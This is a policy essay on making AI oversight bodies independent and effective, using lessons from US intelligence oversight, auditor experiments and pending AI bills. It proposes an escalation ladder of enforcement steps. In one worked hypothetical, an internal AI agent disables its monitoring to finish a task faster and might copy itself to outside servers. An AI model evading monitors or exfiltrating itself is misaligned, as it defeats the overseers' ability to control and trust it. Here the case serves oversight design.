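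Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise judgements on matters such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that the centre's findings might be altered or muted to please the technology industry. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. That argument has some merit, because a centre with $10 million a year and no permanent head needs powerful support.

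Informal reporting is still worrying because it leaves few records. If a White House official phones to ask for softer wording, neither Congress nor the public is likely to hear about it. Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing its reports, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. A testing body that reports to politicians should do so in writing, send the same technical findings to the legislature, and log every change that anyone outside the body requests. It could then keep its access to the president while preserving evidence of any interference.

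OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A developer may sincerely want a capable government tester, but a tester that owes its budget to a developer's lobbying has a reason to favour that developer. It could then lack independence from both the government and the companies.

### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The United States has tried putting an independent watchdog inside the government to review secret, technical programmes. The 9/11 Commission recommended a board to protect civil liberties during the fight against terrorism, and Congress created one in 2004 within the president's office. In 2007 Lanny Davis, its only Democrat, resigned after the White House made more than 200 changes to the board's first report to Congress.

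Congress responded that year by making the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board a separate agency. The Senate confirms its five members to staggered six-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The board has access to classified material and can examine counterterrorism programmes and give advice, but it cannot order an agency to stop anything. Presidents and the Senate took until 2012 to fill enough seats for the board to operate. It got its first full-time chair in May 2013, a few days before newspapers published the first of Edward Snowden's leaks.

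In January 2014 the board published a long, mostly unclassified report on the collection of Americans' phone records, which the intelligence committees had not done. Three of its five members concluded that the law did not authorise the programme and that the government should end it. The report found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. The board was only partly responsible, since Snowden's leaks had already caused an uproar and a court had also ruled against the programme, but it gave legislators an authoritative account of what the programme had achieved.

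The board was also willing to disappoint critics of surveillance. Later in 2014 it judged another large programme, which collects foreigners' communications from American companies, to be mostly lawful and valuable, and proposed limited changes. In 2023 a majority of its members went further, recommending that a court approve most searches of that material for information about Americans. Congress renewed the programme in 2024 without that requirement.

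In January 2025 the Trump administration asked the board's three Democratic members to resign and dismissed them when they refused. One of them, Edward Felten, was a Princeton computer scientist, so the board lost technical knowledge as well as votes. Only one member, a Republican, was left, and the board needs three to make decisions. Staff could continue some existing work, but the board could not begin new investigations or issue reports in its own name.

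Felten and another dismissed member, Travis LeBlanc, sued. The 2007 law did not expressly limit the president's power to dismiss members, but in May 2025 a federal judge ruled that the board's purpose implied such a limit. An appeals court put the ruling on hold within weeks. For anyone founding an AI oversight body, the speed of the board's collapse is more alarming than the legal argument. The board had fixed terms, seats for both parties, security clearances and a good record, and the president disabled it in a few days. Even without dismissals, it had lacked enough members to act for much of its existence.

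### Can the law protect reviewers from dismissal?

The usual American protection is a clause that lets the president dismiss members of an agency only for a good reason, such as neglecting their duties. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld such a clause for the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Congress later used similar clauses for many other agencies.

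The government challenged that arrangement in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, in March 2025 without giving any of the reasons the law allows. The Supreme Court had to consider whether the clause protecting her was constitutional and whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*. The government argued that the constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. Slaughter argued that Congress creates these agencies and may protect some of their work from daily politics.

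In September 2025 the Supreme Court allowed the president to keep Slaughter out of office while it considered her case, as it had done earlier that year with members of other agencies. At the December 2025 arguments, most of the justices seemed inclined to side with the president. A legal limit on the president's power to dismiss the leaders of a federal AI overseer would therefore, on its own, be very weak protection for its independence.

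Congress could put the overseer in the legislative branch instead. The head of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, serves a single 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an officer whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. The overseer could therefore investigate developers and publish its findings, but a separate agency would have to enforce the law. This division is reasonable because the investigators would keep working even if the president replaced the enforcers.

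The ruling in Slaughter's case concerns federal officials, so a state could still protect its own reviewers from its governor. Britain and the EU have different constitutional rules, but neither has yet used them to make its AI testers independent of the executive. Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to a government department, and the EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission. Both rely more on custom and professional reputation than on legal protection for their independence.

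### What each remedy leaves open

No single rule protects a reviewer from the developer, the government and its own staff's ambitions.

| Remedy | What it helps to prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled industry funding | One company withholding a reviewer's fee | The companies lobby together for a smaller budget |
| Assignment by a third party | A company choosing a gentle reviewer | Whoever makes the assignments chooses one instead |
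| Fixed terms | Dismissal after an unwelcome finding | Seats stay empty, or members court reappointment |
| Rotation | Reviewers growing too close to one company | Reviewers sympathise with the whole industry |
| Limits on later employment | Reviewers pleasing a future employer | Good candidates refuse the job |
| More than one reviewer | A single soft report going unchallenged | Reviewers share blind spots or leave the work to each other |

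The best evidence on how to pay and assign auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 factories. About half kept the existing system, in which each factory chose and paid its auditor. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had independent engineers repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid these auditors more for accuracy.

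Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer rely on a false report.

These effects are large, but the researchers changed assignment, payment and repeated measurements all at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Smoke readings also have a right answer that a second engineer can find the same week, while much of an AI evaluator's work is judgement, which is harder to check. The experiment still gives strong reason to doubt any system in which the company picks and pays its own evaluator, and it suggests that anyone founding an oversight body should adopt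 all three changes together.

Assigning reviewers to companies is politically difficult, because the companies that benefit from choosing their own will fight to keep the choice. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people blamed rating agencies for giving high marks to bad mortgage investments whose sellers had paid for the ratings. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign the agencies that would make the first ratings of such investments. The final law required the regulator to study the idea first, and the regulator never adopted it. Assignment also needs a reasonable number of qualified reviewers. With only three, the assigning body would have little choice, and each reviewer could guess which company it would get next.

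A levy on developers would provide steady funding without letting any of them pay a reviewer directly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, though Congress still decides how much it may spend. A levy would be less stable in AI because there are far fewer companies. If six developers shared a $60 million budget equally, a merger or departure could remove $10 million. The law should therefore fix the total, make the remaining companies cover any shortfall, and require a reserve that would fund at least a year's work.

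Fixed terms work best when members cannot serve a second one, because a member hoping for reappointment has a reason to please whoever decides it, as does an auditor hoping for renewal. Members should also stay until their successors arrive, and the body should be able to act with however many members remain. These rules would have prevented some of the years in which the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board sat idle, but they would not have protected it from a president who dismissed almost all its members.

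Rotation is easier for private auditors than for a small public body. American law requires the partner in charge of a listed company's audit to change every five years, but the firm can stay. AI evaluation firms could rotate their lead evaluators in the same way, so that the firm keeps its knowledge of the developer but no individual's career depends on that client. However, the new lead would still have a reason to please the developer, because the firm would want to keep the contract.

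Evidence is mixed on whether officials favour the firms that might later hire them. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that American patent examiners granted more patents to clients of the law firms that later hired them. But deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, found that lawyers at the SEC, the US financial regulator, generally enforced the law more vigorously if they later moved to firms that defend companies against the SEC. They may have done so to show future employers their skill.

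How the prospect of a later job affects a reviewer's work may depend on what a future employer can see and value. A law firm wants someone who wins difficult cases, and those are public. An AI developer might likewise want to hire the person who found the most serious flaw in its model, but it might also favour reviewers who were easy to work with. A ban on joining any frontier developer for several years would prevent favours but deter most good recruits. A better rule would bar reviewers for a year from joining a company they had reviewed, with part of their salary paid if the ban kept them out of work. The rule should also cover consulting, shares and job negotiations, since a ban on employment alone is easy to avoid.

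A second reviewer helps only if the developer can't choose the more favourable report. The oversight body should appoint both reviewers and publish both their conclusions. Neither reviewer should see the other's report before submitting their own, which prevents copying and makes it harder for either to leave the work to the other. The government's testing centre could be one of the two. The private reviewer could then expose political interference with the centre's findings, and the centre could show where the private reviewer had been too lenient with the company.

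## Turning findings into consequences

A developer can carry on as before even after an independent reviewer publishes a damning report. US intelligence committees have faced the same problem with spy agencies. Zegart blames weak intelligence oversight partly on limited expertise and partly on who controls the budgets. The committees that know most about the agencies have little control over the agencies' funding, so an agency that dislikes a committee's decision can ask someone else for the money.

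### The satellite programme that Congress kept funding

Congress funds the government in two steps. An authorising committee, such as the Senate Intelligence Committee, examines an agency's work and approves its programmes. The appropriations committees then decide how much money each programme gets. This lets one group of legislators learn the subject while another guards against overspending, but an authorising committee can only threaten to cut a budget, because the appropriators make the actual cuts.

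In most fields the budget is public, so if an agency bypasses an authorising committee by going to the appropriators, the committee's members can object on the Senate floor and propose amendments. Intelligence budgets are mostly secret. A committee may not find out what the appropriators have agreed to, and if it does, it may have no remedy except holding up the whole defence spending bill. The appropriators have little time to examine requests closely. In the 2010 budget, the Senate subcommittee that funds both defence and intelligence handled $636 billion with seven professional staff, or about $91 billion each. Senator Kit Bond said that going through the entire intelligence bill usually took "about twenty minutes". For legislators this busy, it is often easiest to agree to an agency's request. Lee Hamilton said that agencies "frequently, continually bypassed" him when he chaired the House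 Intelligence Committee.

Outsiders rarely see appropriators overrule an oversight committee, but in 2004 Senator Jay Rockefeller described a case on the Senate floor. The Senate Intelligence Committee had voted twice, with support from both parties, to end a secret programme that he considered wasteful and dangerous to national security. Each time, the appropriators kept funding it. The *New York Times* reported that it was a satellite programme whose cost had grown from $5 billion to $9.5 billion, and that the satellites could take photographs only in daylight and clear weather.

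The committee's objections sometimes had an effect. In 2009 a congressional staffer told Zegart that the Senate had opposed three satellite programmes in five years and that two of them were now dead, though Congress had kept them funded "longer than they should have been". Outsiders can't check whether the committee was right about the satellites. Even so, it is a bad arrangement when people who have studied a programme for months are overruled by people who have spent minutes on it. Several attempts to give one committee both powers have failed.

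### Who could overrule an AI overseer

A frontier developer could ask a second office to approve what the first refused, even though no appropriator funds it. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by Sen. Gillibrand's office, senators asked the administration which agencies and officials decide whether a company may release, export or keep running a model. They named seven candidates, including the Commerce Department, the National Security Agency and the National Security Council. If senators have to ask who decides, a developer with good lobbyists may know better than they do which office is most likely to approve its request.

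Having several offices is dangerous only if one of them can reverse another's refusal. Suppose three offices each misjudge a model 20 per cent of the time, independently. A dangerous model gets through 49 per cent of the time if the developer needs approval from only one office, and less than 1 per cent of the time if it needs approval from all three. But requiring all three approvals also blocks 49 per cent of safe models. Real offices would read the same evidence and so make fewer independent mistakes, which would make both effects smaller.

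Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. This wouldn't recreate the satellite problem, because it would add another office that can say no. That problem is more likely to arise when a White House official overrules the testing centre, a military customer wants the model anyway, or a federal approval cancels a state's objection.

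A law can make such reversals harder without giving every office a veto. If an office overturns a refusal, the law could require it to read the original findings, publish its reasons and notify the legislature before the developer goes ahead. The first office should also send each refusal to the others the same day, since the intelligence committees suffered as much from not knowing about the appropriators' decisions as from having no power to change them.

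### Whether oversight changes conduct

Congress can also press an agency by holding hearings, and Feinstein tried to measure whether they work. Feinstein collected 14,431 "infractions" by federal agencies, meaning criticisms in newspaper editorials, inspectors general's reports and the Government Accountability Office's lists of top challenges. For each one, Feinstein recorded whether Congress held a hearing on it within a year and whether it came up again the following year. Infractions that got a hearing were 18.5 per cent less likely to recur than similar ones that didn't. Agencies committed an average of 656 infractions a year, 239 of which recurred the next year. Feinstein estimates that hearings prevented another 47 from recurring.

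The study opens with the example of defective Firestone tyres. In 2000, after the tyres had caused more than a hundred deaths, Congress ordered the road safety agency to build a system for spotting defects by mid-2002. The agency was slow, and legislators criticised its head at a hearing in 2002. Nine months later, the agency had finished the first phase, and two years after that it issued the first recall based on the system's data.

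The 18.5 per cent figure is hard to interpret because Congress doesn't choose its hearings at random. Feinstein finds that committees tend to hold them when a new law is a credible threat, and an agency facing that threat might have changed its behaviour without a hearing. The measure also counts whether somebody repeated the criticism, which may stop even if the problem continues, because an editorial writer loses interest after a hearing or the agency learns to hide the problem better.

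Ban and Hill (2025), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, avoided the second difficulty by measuring agencies' performance directly. They studied improper payments, those that an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount. These came to $247 billion in the 2022 financial year. Both parties want fewer of them, and agencies estimate the rate by auditing samples of past payments. Ban and Hill matched these rates from 2000 to 2021 with hearings on the subject, and compared programmes whose agencies had to testify with those whose agencies did not.

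Improper payment rates fell only slightly in the years after a congressional hearing. The average effect of a hearing was about a tenth of the 1 per cent annual fall that the White House budget office has treated as a success for a programme. Congress held 80 hearings on improper payments between 2003 and 2021 and passed several laws, but the average rate among the audited programmes rose from 4.0 per cent in 2005 to 5.9 per cent in 2021.

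In the year of the hearing, the reported rate rose. Ban and Hill think this was probably because officials had started looking harder for mistakes. An AI overseer should expect the same after a tough inspection, because a developer that improves its monitoring will report more incidents. Punishing the developer for that increase would discourage it from monitoring closely.

Ban and Hill's study has selection problems too, since committees may call the agencies that worry them most, although Ban and Hill found no sign that improper payment rates were already changing before the hearings. The study also measures only what a hearing adds to the effect of knowing that one could be called at any time. Some improper payments happen because an applicant lacks the right documents, and putting pressure on officials will not fix that.

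The two studies can be reconciled because they examined different kinds of problem. An agency could fix many of the infractions Feinstein studied by stopping an activity or finishing a task, such as the tyre database, whereas improper payments come from thousands of small errors. An AI developer can quickly run a test it skipped, and a public reprimand may be enough to make it do so. Weak monitoring across hundreds of internal systems looks more like improper payments, and to correct it an overseer needs deadlines, repeated measurement and penalties. Both studies concern government agencies, so it is uncertain how far either result applies to a company.

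### Supervision and its risks

Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* proposes going beyond hearings to supervision, which combines strong powers to gather information with discretion over how to act on it. The model comes from banking, where supervisors can read internal documents, interview staff at any level, evaluate new products before launch and require changes when they see a worrying pattern. They don't have to wait for evidence of a crime or for a legislature to write a specific rule.

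Wills proposes that the law forbid certain AI activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors would start with regular reports and could then request more information, sit in on meetings and learn about unreleased models. At first they might mainly spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

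Discretion suits a field where nobody can yet write a complete list of rules. It also gives companies a reason to be candid, because cooperative ones can expect lighter treatment. But it also allows supervisors to do nothing, and Wills lists excessive deference to the industry among the main risks. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. They had the information and powers that Wills recommends, yet the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had found many of the bank's weaknesses and had not made it fix them fast enough.

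American banking law tries to limit deference to banks by giving regulators less choice. Since 1991 it has required them to take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital falls, and normally to close the bank within 90 days once its capital is almost gone. These rules didn't help with Silicon Valley Bank, which still counted as well capitalised shortly before it failed. Automatic triggers depend on accurate measurement, and AI has no measure as well established as the capital ratio.

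The opposite risk is arbitrariness, which Wills also acknowledges. On 2 June 2026 an executive order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of new AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls affecting frontier models. The Center for American Progress, a think tank often critical of the administration, argues that this and other steps amounted to licensing in practice. According to Rep. Liccardo's office, members of Congress from both parties then asked the department what "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" it had applied. Developers can hardly comply with standards that have not been made public.

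Supervisors can keep their discretion and still publish the grounds on which they will act, give written reasons each time they act, and let the company appeal. They should also publish decisions not to act, with trade secrets removed, because otherwise outsiders can't see that a supervisor is deferring to a company until something goes wrong.

### Three bills and Anthropic's draft

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress in December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ on who does the testing and how much the government must show.

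The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with Democratic and Republican sponsors, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or public use. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do the testing. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also use these organisations but would not set binding federal safety standards. Trahan introduced the first version in July with a Republican, Jay Obernolte, who has not formally joined the revised one.

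Anthropic has circulated a fourth proposal, which Politico published in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a model could be blocked only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Commerce would also have to persuade a federal court.

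| Proposal | Who tests | Who may block a model | On what showing | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | Commerce Secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The regulator, by refusing approval | The developer has to win approval | Before release |
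| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Private organisations licensed by Commerce | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | By emergency order; routine reports at least every six months |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, if Commerce asks | Imminent risk above the casualty or damage threshold | Evaluators warn Commerce within 72 hours of finishing; the court then has to rule |

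Supporters of private testing argue that a government can't simply run the tests because good ones don't exist yet. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* makes this case for the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. The lack of good tests is a fair reason not to write particular ones into law, but private testers have the same problem. The stronger objection to the SAFE AI Act is that the Commerce Department's testing centre couldn't pay for many evaluators inside several companies on its current $10 million a year. Self-certification is the weakest of the arrangements. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, quoted by Hashim, expects auditors under Anthropic's draft to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits".

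The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by Rep. Trahan's office, requires verifiers to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't withhold it. Verifiers must cover internal use as well as released models. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, and violations cost up to $1 million for each day they continue. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that three of the four kinds of reportable incident need not involve any harm, but objects that the government could still act only on large events.

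The same text may also let the US Attorney General shield a company from state lawsuits. The Commerce Department receives the reports, but the Attorney General decides whether to sue for the penalties. State attorneys general who have opted in can sue too, unless the federal government is already suing the same company over the same violation. If a state sues first and the federal government follows, the court must pause the state's case. An Attorney General who wanted to protect a company could therefore bring a weak case and settle it for a small sum. Letting the state's case continue would fix this.

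### Who should have to prove what

The proposals differ on who should bear the burden of proof. Representative Celeste Maloy, the SAFE AI Act's Republican sponsor, thinks companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before a system is widely used, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office. The best argument for this is that the developer holds the evidence, so if the government must prove danger, a company benefits from not running the test that would reveal it.

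Developers can reply that testing can never prove a model harmless, so a hostile regulator could always ask for more tests. The FRONTIER Act's defenders want the government to step in less often. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the Act for leaving most of the work to specialists and having the Commerce Department intervene only when catastrophic risk is imminent.

Anthropic's draft goes furthest in protecting the developer. Commerce must make a detailed case separate from the evaluators' findings, and the court owes no deference to either. The court must also consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies". The company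 later said it would revise the wording on state laws, and suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other complaints.

There is a decent case for involving a court, because judges are harder to pressure than officials the president can fire. The case is stronger for a company that the executive branch has already treated as an enemy, and Hashim thinks this treatment explains much of the draft. But a judge who knows nothing about AI would have to decide every technical question from scratch while the model kept running, and would be instructed to consider the harms on only one side.

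A simple calculation shows why the two sides talk past each other. A temporary halt is worth ordering if

p × H > C

where p is the probability that the halt prevents the harm, H is the size of the harm and C is the cost of the halt. If a two-week halt costs everyone $200 million, preventing $1 billion of damage justifies it when p is above 20 per cent. For $50 billion of damage, 0.4 per cent is enough. A rule that asks only whether harm is "imminent" ignores this difference. Nobody can estimate 0.4 per cent with any confidence, though, and an official who wants to block a model can always imagine a bigger disaster.

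The sensible compromise is to divide the burden of proof. The developer should have to prove that it ran the agreed tests, reported the results and fixed the problems they revealed, since it can prove all of these. The government should have to justify a halt. A short halt should require little evidence and a long one much more.

### A ladder of responses

An oversight body that can only send a polite letter or order a shutdown will nearly always send the letter. It needs steps in between, each with a deadline and a rule for what happens if nobody acts. The deadlines below are suggestions, in calendar days.

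| Step | Evidence needed | Deadline | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written query | An unexplained gap or a credible complaint | The developer answers within 5 days | The query becomes a demand for records |
| Compulsory demand for records and interviews | A missing, late or inconsistent answer | 10 days; the developer must preserve records at once | Daily fines start, and the body may assume the missing records are unfavourable |
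| Corrective plan | A confirmed failure | A plan within 10 days, with a date for each repair and a retest | Fines start and the body restricts the affected use |
| Restriction, such as barring a model from editing code without human approval | Reasonable grounds to think that a safeguard doesn't work | Takes effect within 48 hours and lasts 30 days | The restriction lapses unless the body renews it with written reasons |
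| Emergency halt | Reasonable grounds to expect severe harm before a milder step could work | Takes effect at once; the body applies to a court within 14 days | The halt lapses, and the body's head must explain why in public |
| Long halt or recall | Evidence that satisfies a court that the danger is serious and milder steps won't remove it | The court rules within 30 days; the emergency halt continues meanwhile | The halt becomes a restriction |

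The first three steps escalate by default. If supervisors put off a difficult conversation, as Silicon Valley Bank's apparently did, the case would still move up unless a named official signed a reason for stopping it that the legislature can read. The last three steps are more severe, so they weaken or expire by default, which prevents an official from keeping a company shut down indefinitely by failing to act.

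Suppose a developer's code records show 40 changes by an internal AI agent, but its monitoring log shows only 31 of them. The oversight body sends a query. Five days later the company blames a logging fault but offers no evidence, so the body demands the records. They show that the agent had switched off the monitor to finish a task faster. Because this confirms a failure, the company must submit a corrective plan, and the body bars the agent from touching monitoring code until a retest. If the records had shown the agent copying itself to outside servers, the body should have gone straight to an emergency halt. An overseer should usually follow these steps in order, but it must be free to skip some when the evidence is bad enough.

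Fines need to grow with the company, so a share of revenue, as in the EU's law, works better than a fixed amount. A developer that earns $50 million a day could treat a penalty of $1 million a day as a 2 per cent tax and keep ignoring the overseer.

A halt order must also specify what has to stop. Ending public access does little if the danger comes from internal use, and stopping every copy at once could harm a hospital that relies on the model. The body should therefore work out with each developer in advance how to stop a model and which users would need warning or a substitute. No order can recall a model whose weights the public has already downloaded, so for those models the body has to escalate its enforcement measures before release.

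Many reviewers, including METR and Britain's AI Security Institute, can't fine or halt a developer. They can still use the lower steps by agreement, but another body must handle the higher ones. A law could require the responsible regulator to act on each serious finding within ten days or publish its reasons for not acting. In Britain, such a rule would create the link that the Ada Lovelace Institute says is missing between the AI Security Institute's findings and regulatory action.

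## Why reforms of intelligence oversight failed and how to make rules last

Enforcement powers are useful only while legislators keep them in force and fund the people who use them. Congress has known for decades what is wrong with its oversight of intelligence and has tried several times to fix it. It created new committees fairly readily, but its attempts to give them control of money failed.

### The reforms of the 1970s

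Proposals for a special intelligence committee predate the scandals that led Congress to create one. A government commission recommended a joint committee of both chambers in 1955, and Senator Mike Mansfield proposed something similar, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Senate rejected Mansfield's plan in 1956 by 59 votes to 27.

In 1974 Congress barred spending on covert action unless the president told it why the operation mattered to national security. The next year, after press reports of domestic spying, each chamber set up a temporary committee to investigate. Senator Frank Church's committee negotiated with the White House over secrets and published long reports. Representative Otis Pike's committee fought the administration over documents, and in January 1976 the House voted to withhold the committee's final report, which leaked anyway. The Senate created a permanent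 intelligence committee that May, and the House followed in July 1977.

These reforms achieved a good deal. Congress now had staff who worked only on intelligence, and it began passing annual laws to authorise intelligence spending. A 1978 law required the government to get a special court's approval for much of its intelligence surveillance inside the United States. In 1980 Congress required agencies by law to keep both committees "fully and currently informed", as President Carter had ordered two years earlier, and to report illegal activities and significant failures. After the Iran-Contra affair, it gave the CIA a Senate-confirmed inspector general who must tell the committees about serious problems. That office later found that CIA employees had improperly accessed the Senate committee's files, so it was at least sometimes willing to embarrass its own agency.

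### What Congress did after the 9/11 Commission

In July 2004 the 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional". It recommended a joint committee with the power to send bills to both chambers. Failing that, it wanted each chamber's intelligence committee to fund programmes as well as approve them, which would have ended the split between those powers that let agencies go around the committees.

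The Senate acted within eleven weeks. It cut its intelligence committee from 17 members to 15, limited the majority party to one seat more than the minority, and created a subcommittee for oversight. The committee also gained the right to review nominees for senior civilian intelligence posts, and other committees lost some of their power to change its bills. The Senate also ended term limits for committee members and gave each member a dedicated staffer.

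The proposal to move control of spending did much worse. The Senate defeated it by 73 votes to 24, and the House never voted on such a proposal. The Senate agreed instead to set up an intelligence appropriations subcommittee. The defence subcommittee, which would have lost control of intelligence spending, opposed the change. Zegart reported in 2011 that the new subcommittee had never met. In 2007 the two sides settled for letting their staff attend each other's hearings. The appropriators said this made the subcommittee unnecessary, while Senator Kit Bond called the deal "weak".

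In January 2007, days after taking control of the House, Democrats created a panel of 13 members drawn from the appropriations and intelligence committees. The panel studied the intelligence budget and made recommendations, but the defence subcommittee was free to ignore them. Republicans abolished the panel in January 2011, when they took control of the House. The arrangement that replaced it let three appropriators attend the intelligence committee's hearings.

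Congress weakened its own auditor in a similar way. The 2010 law that reaffirmed the Government Accountability Office's authority over intelligence agencies let the Director of National Intelligence set the terms. The Congressional Research Service counts the law among several that strengthened oversight, but Zegart thought it made audits "possible but unlikely". Her reading is more convincing because the director, whose agencies were under review, later wrote a broad exception for them.

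Congress was therefore willing to make changes that took nothing away from powerful committees. When a reform would have taken power from the appropriators, Congress rejected it, made it advisory or didn't carry it out.

### Votes and territory

Zegart attributes this to the interests of individual legislators, who win few votes by working on intelligence. In the twenty years before she wrote, voters never considered foreign policy the most important issue in a presidential election. Inside Congress, one committee can gain power over money only if another loses it, and appropriators value that power for its own sake and for the benefits it brings their districts.

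If intelligence oversight is unrewarding, influential legislators are likely to avoid it. To test this, Zegart counted how many members of each intelligence committee also held one of their chamber's top posts.

| Committee | 1977 (House: 1978) | 1987 | 1997 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 6 of 17 (35%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 9 of 19 (47%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| House | 6 of 13 (46%) | 8 of 17 (47%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |

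The Senate's fall from 73 to 33 per cent is less striking because the committee had about the same share of influential members in 2007 as in 1977, when it was new, so 1987 may have been an unusual peak. The committee is also so small that moving one senator changes the share by about seven points. The House figures support her argument better. They barely changed for twenty years and then dropped after the 2001 attacks, just when intelligence might have been expected to become more attractive. Part of that drop came from the committee growing by four seats, but the number of influential members fell too.

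The 73–24 vote against the change is the best evidence that committees protect their own power. All 29 members of the Senate Appropriations Committee except Mike DeWine voted against it, and DeWine would have kept his share of the power because he also sat on the intelligence committee. But senators outside the Appropriations Committee also opposed the change by roughly two to one, and they cast about 45 of the 73 votes against it.

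They may have been afraid to annoy the people who fund projects in their states, or worried that their own committees would be next. Both reasons fit Zegart's account, but some may have agreed with the arguments against the change. Opponents said it would separate intelligence from the military operations it supports, give too much power to a small group, and remove a useful check by having the same people approve and fund a programme. These objections are reasonable, and an appropriator could sincerely believe them while also benefiting from them.

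### Other explanations

Congress divided power between the committees through its own rules, which it can change without the president's signature. Much of the public criticism after 2001 instead blamed the White House for hiding programmes from Congress. Secrecy does hamper oversight, and it may also help to keep the division in place. Intelligence spending has been inside the defence budget since 1952, and the Congressional Research Service reports that some intelligence officials think this protects it from scrutiny and cuts. The government has published the total since 2007. James Clapper, a former Director of National Intelligence, has suggested that nothing now prevents a separate intelligence budget, but most of the details are still classified, so an open debate on it would be difficult.

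Growing partisanship is another possible explanation. Zegart told the political scientist Henry Farrell in an interview that the committees were meant to be far more bipartisan than the rest of Congress, and that partisan oversight destroys the trust intelligence agencies depend on. Partisanship probably explains some of the bitterness on the House committee in recent years, but it doesn't explain the failed budget reforms. Neither party had more than 51 senators in 2004, so the 73 votes must have come from both. Three years later, a House controlled by the other party chose an advisory panel. Partisanship seems to have worsened an existing weakness.

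Defenders of the system think critics exaggerate. The Congressional Research Service sets out their case that overlapping committees let more members of Congress know about secret programmes, that the two chambers' separate approaches provide a second opinion, and that Congress has achieved several of the commission's aims without changing its rules. Defenders can also point out that the intelligence officials among Zegart's interviewees were judging their own overseers. Clapper, for example, supported independent oversight but complained that it sometimes turned into micromanagement, so an official who calls oversight bad may mean that there is too much of it.

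The two sides disagree partly because they are judging different functions of oversight. The 1970s reforms made it harder, and illegal, for agencies to hide their activities from Congress, an achievement critics sometimes underrate. But the reforms didn't give the best-informed committees enough power to stop a bad programme, and forty years of smaller changes haven't fixed that. An AI law could easily have the same fault if it focused on what developers must disclose and left the reviewers dependent on someone else for money and enforcement.

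### Review bodies in Britain, Canada and the Netherlands

Other democracies give some of this work to specialised bodies, several of which include people who never have to win an election.

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both houses of Parliament. A 2013 law made it a committee of Parliament and let it examine past operations. Parliament now appoints its members from the prime minister's nominees. Agency heads can no longer refuse it information, but ministers still can. The prime minister can also remove passages from its reports on security grounds.

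The committee has produced serious findings. Its 2018 report on the treatment of detainees after 2001 found 232 cases in which British personnel kept supplying questions to allies they knew or suspected were mistreating the prisoner. But the committee ended that inquiry early because the government would not let it interview the officers it wanted. Its report on Russian interference reached the prime minister in October 2019 but came out only in July 2020, after a general election. The committee has also complained that its staff belong to the Cabinet Office, one of the bodies it oversees. In 2025 its chair, Lord Beamish, warned publicly that it had too few staff to do its job.

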